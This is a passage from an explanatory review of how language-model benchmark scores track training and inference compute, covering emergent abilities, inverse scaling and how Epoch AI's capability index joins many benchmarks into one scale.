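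The study tested the method by hiding the results of the largest models, fitting the curve to the rest and comparing its predictions with the hidden results. When predicting one order of magnitude ahead in compute, the average error on the combined benchmarks was 6 percentage points, and it grew as the predictions extended further. The fit also had to include some models that had already begun to improve, because data from weak models alone gave little indication of how steep the rise would be. Single tasks within BIG-Bench were harder to predict than the total. The error was below 10% on more than half of them, but the predictions were far off for a minority, particularly among multiple-choice tasks.

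Owen's models date from before 2023, when post-training, the stages after pre-training on raw text, mattered less than it does now. Today hundreds of models may share a single compute figure. One research team analysed entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, and found that more than 600 were modified versions of Llama 3 8B. These all have the same pre-training compute, so it cannot explain any of the differences between their scores.

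### Fitting the upper edge

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that a competent developer could attain with a given level of compute, rather than the score a model will typically get. The study used about 5,000 existing results and new evaluations of more than 2,000 further models, on six benchmarks. The models were released between 2022 and March 2026.

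For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues estimate the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, the score that only 2% of models exceed. They avoid the mean because it depends on how many careless or specialised versions people upload, and a curve fitted to it underestimates the scores that the compute allows. They avoid the maximum because it tends to rise as more people try, and a single odd model can determine it. For example, one modified version of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best version scored 36%. The name of the top-scoring version includes the word "Benchmaxx". Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but a general improvement would normally show up in several versions, so a single unusually high score may come from leaked questions or from training for the test.

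To fit a percentile, they replace the usual squared error with the "pinball loss". With r as the model's score minus the height of the curve, the penalty is

0.98 × r if the model lies above the curve, and 0.02 × |r| if it lies below

Suppose 5 of 100 models with the same compute are above the curve. Moving the curve up by one point lowers the penalty for those 5 models by 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 and raises it for the other 95 by 95 × 0.02 = 1.9, so the total penalty falls. With 2 models above and 98 below, both changes equal 1.96, so the curve stops there, at the 98th percentile.

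The curve is a standard sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, but with an adjustable floor and height. Zhang and colleagues do not allow it to fall as compute rises. A curve with more bends fitted the data about equally well but transferred slightly less well to later models.

They tested that transfer by dividing the leaderboard into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024 and January to March 2025. They fitted the curve on each of the first three periods and checked it on the next. If the curve still holds, 98% of the new models should lie on or below it. The actual share stayed within 2 percentage points of that target on four of the six benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MuSR (a test of reasoning over several steps).

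This result is less strict than it sounds, because the share below the curve cannot exceed 100%, so a curve placed far too high would also miss the target by only 2 points. Pinball loss does penalise such a curve, since the loss grows with distance, and it also stayed stable on these four benchmarks. Averaged over all six, the sigmoid's pinball loss on later models was about a fifth lower than that of a flat line that ignores compute. The tests also covered only one period ahead and only levels of compute found in both periods. They show that the relation held steady for a few months, but not whether it extends to larger models.

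Mathematics was the clear exception. More new models than expected scored above the old curve on MATH Level 5, because the attainable score kept rising. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, showed a smaller upward shift. Zhang and colleagues extended the check by a year, to March 2026, with models they evaluated themselves. The leaderboard curves still marked the upper limit on the other benchmarks, but several newer models scored above the curve on MATH Level 5, mainly models trained with large amounts of compute.

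For a training budget of 10²⁴ FLOP, not quite twice Chinchilla's, a fit to all periods together gives these attainable scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Obeying precise instructions | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied difficult language tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning over several steps | 54% |
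| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 42% |

The figure for mathematics is the most out of date. In a separate fit on model size and release date, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable MATH Level 5 score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. Training such a model on 13 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁴ FLOP. On MMLU-Pro, the attainable score for the same size rose only from 15% to 52%. Competition mathematics no longer seems to depend on model size the way factual knowledge does.

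Post-training explains much of this difference. Before post-training, models score close to the attainable level on MMLU-Pro but fall far short of it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Among these models, one trained with more compute quite often scores lower than one trained with less. After post-training, the best scores at each level of compute rise much more consistently as compute increases.

The results above are for open models, whose developers publish enough detail to estimate their compute. Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on a much smaller set of leading commercial models for which Epoch AI had compute estimates. The attainable score on GPQA Diamond clearly rose with compute, but they saw no gain on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

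Calibrating a new benchmark by testing thousands of old models to find the upper edge would be expensive, so Zhang and colleagues devised a way to choose which ones to test. Their method favours models that help determine the shape of the sigmoid, spreads the selection across the whole range of compute, and counts larger models as costlier. With about 20% of the full testing budget, it recovered nearly the same curves, and on GPQA and MuSR 5% was enough.

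### Compute against the calendar

If recipes keep improving, the release date may predict scores as well as compute does. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They wanted to forecast how well AI agents, models that use tools and work through a task in many steps, would do on tests of software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. There were too few agent results to check a forecasting method, so they checked it with 38 models on the six leaderboard benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues also used.

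They tried six routes to a score. Two go straight from compute or from release date to the benchmark. The other four pass through a general measure of capability, either a weighted average of benchmark scores or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Pimpale and colleagues fitted each route to earlier models and predicted the best scores among later ones. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

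| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through average of benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

These are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight. The intermediate step improved both forecasts from release date, but it improved only one of the two forecasts from compute and made the other much worse. The errors are based on very few models, because only those that set a new best score counted, and some test periods lasted just two months. The ranking of the forecasting methods could easily change with more data.

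Release date did better overall than compute at predicting the best models, probably because it reflects both growing compute and improving training recipes. It did worse at predicting every model released, with a typical error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for compute. This is unsurprising, because developers release small models alongside their largest ones. Pimpale and colleagues chose release date and Elo for their agent forecasts, partly because both are public for most leading models.

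Their agent tests also show how much a score can change while training compute stays fixed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, when it had only a few simple tools. It solved 62% with the best publicly known set-up. This 29-point gap is larger than the gain that Denain found on GPQA Diamond from a hundredfold increase in compute.

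Training compute predicts fairly well what developers can attain on many benchmarks, but it is a poor predictor of any particular model's score. An evaluator can therefore learn more from an unexpectedly high score than from a low one. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 70% on MMLU-Pro, where about 56% has been attainable with that much compute, the evaluator has good reason to look for a new training method, leaked answers or a mistake in the compute estimate. A score of 40% is much less informative, because weak post-training or a poor prompt could easily explain it.

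## Where does the relation between compute and performance break down?

On some tests, using ten times as much training compute leaves the score unchanged, and on a few it lowers the score. Since late 2024, developers have also raised scores by having models reason at length before they answer, and the usual estimate of training compute doesn't count the compute used for that reasoning. In all these cases, a trend line fitted to older models gives misleading predictions, but an evaluator who knows why the relation breaks down can often notice the problem before relying on them.

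### Sudden rises

Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than chance, and neither did Chinchilla, with nearly twice as much compute. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a different kind of model. PaLM, which Google later trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and no major change of design, beat chance. A trend line through the earlier results would have been flat, so it would not have predicted PaLM's improvement.

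Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. Some of the levels of compute at which a model first clearly beat chance were:

| Task | Model family | Training compute (FLOP) |
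|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (answering questions truthfully) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

These thresholds are rough. The two GPT-3 models in the table are adjacent in size but differ in compute by a factor of 13, so a rise that looks sudden may have happened over an order of magnitude of compute. Thresholds also differ between model families. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA only at 10²³. Wei and colleagues add that better training data may lower a threshold.

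Elicitation methods can also have a threshold of training compute below which they don't help. Asking LaMDA to write out its reasoning improved its answers to mathematical word problems only in versions trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Measured performance will therefore rise more steeply with compute if an evaluator uses this prompt on every model than if they ask for the answer alone.

### The choice of metric

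*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that sudden jumps in performance come from the way researchers score the answers. A harsh metric can make steady improvement look sudden.

Take a question whose answer is ten tokens long, and suppose the model gets a point only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate per token:

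| Compute | Accuracy per token | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 10× | 0.80 | 11% |
| 100× | 0.90 | 35% |
| 1,000× | 0.95 | 60% |

The first tenfold increase raises accuracy per token by 20 points but the score by only 10, while the last raises accuracy per token by 5 points and the score by 25. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would probably get nothing right, and an evaluator might conclude that it lacked the ability. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by rescoring the same answers with partial credit. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues looked at how many digits of a sum the models got right, the sudden rise in addition became gradual.

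Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss on the correct answer was already improving while their scores stayed near chance. They did not think this fully explained the jumps, because many occurred on classification tasks, where the model picks one option and errors cannot compound over a long answer. They also could not tell from the loss at what scale the score would start to rise.

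Some of the metrics people care about give no partial credit. A computer program with one wrong token may not run, so a user gains little from a model that gets 90% of the tokens right. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, make this point about practical and policy decisions in general. For such uses, the jump in the score is real even if accuracy per token rises smoothly. Forecasters can still use partial credit by extrapolating the accuracy per token and converting it into the chance of a fully correct answer.

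### Loss thresholds

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that some jumps in performance remained even under gentler metrics. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They then plotted scores against pre-training loss instead of compute. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a larger one that had reached the same loss sooner.

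Scores improved from the start on eight of the benchmarks. On the other four, MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam), and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Format does not explain the difference, since RACE, a reading test in the first group, also consists of multiple-choice exam questions. Du and colleagues suspect that the four are harder.

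They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two smooth metrics. The first, the probability the model gave to the correct option, showed the same threshold. The second was the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), then averages over questions. Lower scores are better. The Brier score improved faster below the threshold, but it also improved slowly above it, which might suggest that learning was gradual after all.

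Du and colleagues caution that a better Brier score does not always mean a better model. For example, suppose a model knows nothing and puts 70% on one of four options at random and 10% on each of the others. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it learns only to spread its guesses evenly, at 25% each, the score improves to 0.75. Its accuracy and the average probability it gives to the correct option are 25% in both cases. The slow early improvement may therefore come from the model becoming less overconfident rather than learning anything about the subject.

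This is good evidence that some jumps do not depend on the metric, at least on exams of this kind. Snell and colleagues also saw a sudden rise in a probability-based metric on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. However, the figure of 2.2 is hard to use elsewhere because loss depends on the text and the tokenizer. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes the match between loss and capability as holding while the pre-training data stays the same. Outside evaluators comparing several companies' models can seldom be sure that the data is the same.

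### Predicting a jump in advance

A threshold identified only after models have crossed it does not help an evaluator whose models all still score at chance. Snell and colleagues tried to predict when performance would rise above chance by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a higher loss, when they are still weaker, and the more examples they get, the earlier this happens.

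Snell and colleagues describe the rise as a flat line with an elbow:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's pre-training loss, B the score at chance and E the loss at which the score begins to climb. They took snapshots of a model partway through its training, fine-tuned each on different amounts of data, and fitted a second formula for the position of the elbow:

E = c + k × (log D)^α

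Here D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and c, k and α are fitted parameters. Finally, they reduced D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to predict the loss at which a model without fine-tuning will start to beat chance.

"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" tested its method on four benchmarks where stronger open models had already risen above chance, so the predictions could be checked. It predicted the loss at which the rise begins to within 0.1 on all four, and often much closer. In some cases it worked using models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed for the rise. But an error of 0.1 is not negligible, because under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, lowering the loss from 2.1 to 2.0 takes about 2.7 times as much compute. Some gaps between models are also larger than fourfold, as PaLM used eight times GPT-3's compute.

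The method needs training examples that resemble the test. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and measured the results on a separate set. A developer who includes test-like tasks in ordinary training may shift the elbow in the same way, which would make its models hard to compare with others.

### Curves that fall or bend

Training on text teaches a model to predict what usually comes next, which is sometimes the wrong answer. Suppose a model is told to finish a famous proverb with a different word from the usual one. A small model that has barely learned the proverb may follow the instruction, while a larger one that has learned it well may give the usual ending. When scores fall as models grow, researchers call it inverse scaling. If still larger models learn to follow the instruction, the score recovers and the curve is U-shaped.

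If performance follows a U-shaped curve, an evaluator can't infer compute from a score, because the same score occurs at two levels of compute. A fitting method can also hide the drop in performance. Zhang and colleagues, for example, fitted curves that could not fall as compute rose. With such a method, an evaluator has to check how far each model's score is from the curve to see that the larger models are doing worse.

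In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed results from Gadre and colleagues to estimate how common irregular curves are. Gadre and colleagues had trained models on several collections of web text and tested them on 46 tasks. On 18 of the tasks (39%), scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against an exponential transform of the loss. The other 28 showed falling scores, a change of direction, heavy noise, no trend at all, or a breakthrough, meaning a rise that fits a sigmoid better than a line.

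The 39% figure comes from one set of models and a strict standard. It counts a task that follows a sigmoid as a failure, although many of other researchers' successful forecasts used sigmoids. The study also compared task performance with pre-training loss, not compute. But within one training recipe, loss falls smoothly as compute grows, so a task with no trend against loss is unlikely to have a clean one against compute.

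More worrying for calibration, the same task produced differently shaped curves in different studies. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those of a second team on ten tasks that both teams used. On CommonsenseQA, the second team's scores followed a clean trend, while Gadre and colleagues' changed direction. The teams used different models and prompts, and Gadre and colleagues' version of the test offered fewer answer choices. On another task, the software Gadre and colleagues used had contained a faulty answer key.

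The text used to measure loss can also change how models compare. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on program code, the order reversed. They advise researchers to plot the data and check the fit in their own setting before relying on a scaling law. Better metrics help with some of these irregularities but do not remove them, according to *Small-Scale Experiments*.

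### Compute at answer time

Reasoning models gain much of their ability after pre-training, through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at problems. The formula 6ND omits the compute used for this training and for the long chains of reasoning the models write out when they answer.

Inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer a problem, needs its own axis on the graph. It can change the score a good deal, but adding it to the training total would not visibly move a point. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 70 billion parameters that processes 10 million tokens on one problem uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about one 400,000th of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

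The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured the effect in McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. The main experiment covered six leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, and five benchmarks. The models made five runs at each task under each set of conditions. They could submit answers repeatedly and, when the conversation grew too long, replace its earlier parts with a summary. The last column below divides each gain by the number of orders of magnitude between the usual budget and the study's:

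| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
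| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is weak evidence that performance is insensitive to the budget, because the study raised the budget by little more than a third and all six models were still improving at the limit. On FrontierMath, ten times the tokens added about as many points as Denain found for ten times the training compute on GPQA Diamond. However, these are different tests, and the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems.

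Some of the gain came from the evaluation's rules rather than from longer reasoning. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, and in half of the runs the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without. People who ask a model expert questions rarely have an answer key, so the lower figure is a better guide to ordinary use, though it still includes runs in which the model submitted a correct answer and later abandoned it.

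McFadyen and colleagues also compared the models' curves by release date. They defined the onset as the token budget at which a model first solves more than 5% of the tasks, and the slope as its gain per tenfold increase in tokens from there until the curve flattens. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six models, the newer model had the earlier onset in 10 or 11 on each of the five benchmarks. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce 11 or more about one time in seven. The newer model had the steeper slope in 12 pairs on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but slope showed little relation to release date on the other three benchmarks. The clearest pattern was at the largest budget, where the newer model ranked higher in 14 pairs on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but in only 8 on HealthBench.

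If newer models gain more from extra tokens, testing them with a small token budget hides progress. Suppose an older and a newer model both score 20% with 100,000 tokens, and each tenfold increase adds 5 points for the older model and 15 for the newer. With 10 million tokens, the older model would score 30% and the newer 50%. An evaluator who tested only with 100,000 tokens would record no improvement.

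McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range. Evaluators who rely on published scores often cannot do this, because 42 of the 61 published sources on these benchmarks that the study checked gave no token limit.

A curve that stops rising with more tokens is also ambiguous. In a simulated attack on a company's network, the scores of the oldest of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, both levelled off before the models ran out of tokens. Sonnet 4.5 was probably too weak to get further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

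### A forecast that missed the reasoning models

In the Epoch AI study *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested how inaccurate the arrival of reasoning models would have made an earlier forecast. They placed models on a single capability scale built from many benchmarks, drew a straight line through the leading models released before September 2024, and extended it by a year. The resulting forecast was slightly too low. Every model that set a new high after the cut-off was a reasoning model, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

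Nobody had published this forecast in 2024. Ho and colleagues made it in retrospect and deliberately chose the least favourable starting date, just as reasoning models appeared. It is reassuring that the miss was small even so, but a year is a short time, and if a trend has become steeper, the gap keeps growing. Their line also ran against release date. The calendar moves on whatever developers spend their compute on, whereas pre-training FLOP need not rise at all when progress comes from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. (Whether the trend really did become steeper in 2024 takes a separate statistical test.)

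### Warning signs

An evaluator can check for most of these problems before relying on a trend:

- Few models lie on the steep part of the curve. Suppose two models a factor of ten apart in compute score 1% and 2% on a 100-question test. A sigmoid through those points reaches 50% after another 5.5 orders of magnitude. If the larger model had answered one more question correctly, the forecast would be 3.1. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, because few models did well on them yet.
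- The models are too alike. The BoolQ benchmark showed no trend in one of the two sets of results that Lourie and colleagues compared, because the models covered only a narrow range of loss. A trend appeared in the other set, which covered a wider one.
- The errors run in one direction over time. If they were random, five new models in a row would all land above the line only about 3% of the time. Models that share a training method are not independent, so such a run may reflect a single change, but that change is what the evaluator needs to find.
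- The result depends on the metric or the token budget. Rescoring the same answers with partial credit is cheap, and rerunning a sample of tasks with ten times the tokens is usually affordable. If the score rises by more than the normal scatter around the line, it should carry its token budget with it, and a reading in compute should use only models tested at the same budget.

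## How are many benchmarks joined into one capability scale?

A benchmark separates models only while their scores lie on the steep part of its curve. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable, and that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense. Neither test can measure the full progress from the early GPT models to o3. Ho and colleagues therefore developed a way to join many benchmarks into one scale, using models tested on several of them as links. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number for general capability.

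Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models appear on the scale, paid for the research and employed two of the five authors. According to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index, the ECI itself is an independent product.

### One curve for each benchmark

The method assumes that every score comes from the same kind of curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the tasks within a benchmark differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can solve one can solve most of the others, so scores rise steeply as capability increases.

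Other researchers fit the same sigmoid with the logarithm of compute as the input, where this method uses capability. Unlike compute, a model's capability isn't a figure that developers can report, so the method estimates it from the scores. The idea comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Educational testers use these models to compare students who sat different exams.

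Suppose two tests, A and B, both have a slope of 2, and A has a difficulty of 1.0. Model X scores 73% on A. Solving the equation for capability gives

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α = 1.0 + ln(0.73 / 0.27) / 2 ≈ 1.5

X also takes test B and scores 27%. That puts X's capability half a unit below B's difficulty, so B's difficulty is 2.0. Model Y has taken only B, where it scores 50%, so its capability is also 2.0. The equation then predicts that Y would score 88% on test A.

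Y can be compared with A only through X. If X's developer had trained it on questions like those in B and raised its score on B to 50%, B's difficulty and Y's capability would both be estimated at 1.5, even though Y had not changed. When many models link the two tests, one such error matters much less, unless most of the models share it.

### Fitting all the scores at once

In practice, nobody knows the difficulties or slopes beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the capabilities, from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They had about five scores for each of the 255 unknowns (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes). About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible pairings of a model with a benchmark had no score.

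The fitting software starts with all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1. It then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. The fit takes a few seconds.

Most of the judgement goes into choosing the data. Epoch AI ran some benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond, with a consistent set-up, but collected results for others from outside sources that often used different prompts and tools for different models. Where one model had several results on a benchmark, Ho and colleagues kept the highest. They left out models with three or fewer benchmark results because these would link the tests only weakly. They also left out software built to help a model with one particular benchmark, since it could make the model look more capable than it generally is.

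The published index has changed since the paper. It now covers 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit, which finds a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of a single best value. Epoch AI publishes the average of each model's range and a 90% interval.

The new version also treats errors near the ends of the curve differently. Least squares, the original method, gives a 5-point miss the same weight everywhere. But on a benchmark with a slope of 2, going from 50% to 55% takes 0.1 units of capability, while going from 94% to 99% takes 0.9. The Bayesian version assumes that scores scatter less near 0% and 100%:

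standard deviation = 2 × s × √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is the expected score and s is the benchmark's typical scatter when p is 50%, which the fit estimates separately for each benchmark. If s is 10 points, the scatter is 6 points when p is 90% and 2 points when p is 99%. A model now enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range provide little information.

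### Choosing the zero and the unit

The equation contains only the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty in the example, which puts X at 101.5 and B at 102, leaves every predicted score the same. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by 10 and dividing every slope by 10 also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The scores therefore cannot determine where zero lies or how large a unit is, so someone has to choose both, as with the 0 and 100 on a thermometer.

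In their paper, Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at a high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The estimates changed little when they used other benchmarks as the reference. The published index uses two models as its fixed points, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ratios of ECI scores are meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. GPT-5's score is about 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but that does not make it 15% more capable, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The two reference models have no intervals around their scores, even though their capability is not known exactly, because every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

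Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI consists of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML of unusual machine-learning problems:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models near 145 ECI, provided its scores are no noisier than WeirdML's. WeirdML still gives some information about models well above or below 145, where nearly all ARC-AGI scores would be close to 0% or 100%.

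### How well one number predicts the scores

The fitted equation accounts for 86% of the variation in the scores. Its typical error is about 10 percentage points, calculated from the mean squared error that Ho and colleagues report. In the middle of the score range on a benchmark with a slope of 2, an error of that size corresponds to 0.2 units of capability, or about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. One score therefore places a model only roughly on the scale, but the average model in the data has seven scores.

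Predictions are better for benchmarks that many models have taken. The equation accounts for 71% of the variation on the average benchmark with more than 25 scores, and 81% on the average benchmark with more than 40. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the data about as well as the sigmoid, which matters for whether equal steps on the scale mean equal gains.

The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is the least certain part of the scale. Suppose the best models have a capability of 2.5 and score 2% on a new test. The test's difficulty is 4.4 if the slope is 2, but 3.5 if the slope is 4. That difference is nearly as large as the capability gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The uncertainty remains until some models score in the middle of the range.

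Errors in a benchmark's answer key also distort capability estimates at the high end. If a tenth of the key is wrong, even a perfect model scores about 90%. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, the basic equation would place that model 1.1 units above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it was. Results from harder benchmarks can correct this, but only for models that have taken them.

Working with whole benchmarks instead of individual questions also makes the fit depend on how the questions are grouped. If someone split MMLU into two halves and entered both, MMLU would count about twice as much, without any new answers. Modeling each question separately would avoid this. Ho and colleagues used overall scores because they wanted as wide a range of tests as possible, and many benchmarks do not publish results for each question.

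### Compute as an outside check

The fit doesn't use training compute, release dates or developers' names. After estimating the models' capabilities, Ho and colleagues plotted them against training compute for the models whose compute they knew. Capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

This result is evidence that the joins between benchmarks are sound, because the scale was built without using compute. If compute had been used, the result would have been close to guaranteed. A bad join between an old set of tests and a new one could have put a jump or a bend in the line. Capability also rose with compute within Meta's Llama families, whose members share a training recipe. This makes it less likely that release date explains the pattern, with newer models having both more compute and higher scores. Converting a capability score back into an amount of compute requires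 further assumptions.

### Signs of more than one ability

A model's particular strengths and weaknesses show up in the residuals, the gaps between its actual scores and those the equation predicts. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than its own prediction. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more for programming and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images.

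They also cite Greg Burnham (2025), who found that two patterns in essentially the same data accounted for most of the differences between models. One was roughly the general capability that the index measures. The other, which Burnham named "Claudiness", combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics, and is common among Claude models. The general index could therefore mislead someone choosing a model for programming, and Epoch AI publishes separate versions for software engineering and mathematics.

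A single scale fits people even less well than it fits models. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can make ARC-AGI both easier and harder than GPQA, so researchers who added human results to the index tried four scales, for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. Their data filled only 6% of the table, and repeated runs of the fit gave different answers. The runs agreed on what the four scales were only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as an average person at every skill. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six.

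### Principal components and model size

Ruan and colleagues had found several dimensions with a different method, principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. The second does the same for the differences that the first leaves unexplained, and so on.

Across their 21 model families, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three together for about 97%. The first was close to an overall average. The second gave most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming. The straight line that relates each component to compute within a family is

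component = θ × log C + ν

Here C is training compute, and each family has its own slope θ and intercept ν. A sigmoid then converts the components into a predicted score on another task. This step works even for models whose compute is secret, and Ruan and colleagues used it to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker models. They call the whole method an observational scaling law because it uses existing models instead of training new ones.

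Their method needs a nearly complete table of scores, and less than 1% of theirs was missing. It also treats scores on the standard benchmarks as linear functions of the components, so a rise from 94% to 99% counts the same as one from 50% to 55%. The method of Ho and colleagues can handle a mostly empty table and tests that range from very easy to very hard, but it allows only one dimension.

Both methods may mistake many separate abilities for one general ability. Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older. An analyst who did not know the children's ages might conclude that foot size and vocabulary reflected a common trait. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that model size can mislead AI researchers in the same way. Larger models do better on nearly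 every test, so the first component may mostly reflect size.

Kearns makes the same objection to factor analysis, which psychologists use to study intelligence and personality. Factor analysis resembles principal component analysis but sets aside part of each score as error specific to that test, such as trouble with an unusual answer format. Kearns cites two earlier studies that used it on language models. In one, of 29 models, the main factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which leaves about half of the variation unexplained. In the other, of 591 models, size explained 25% of the variation in the general factor. These figures show that the factors are related to size, but they fall well short of showing that the factors measure only size.

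Kearns's alternative, which he calls the structured capabilities model, puts size into the equations explicitly:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

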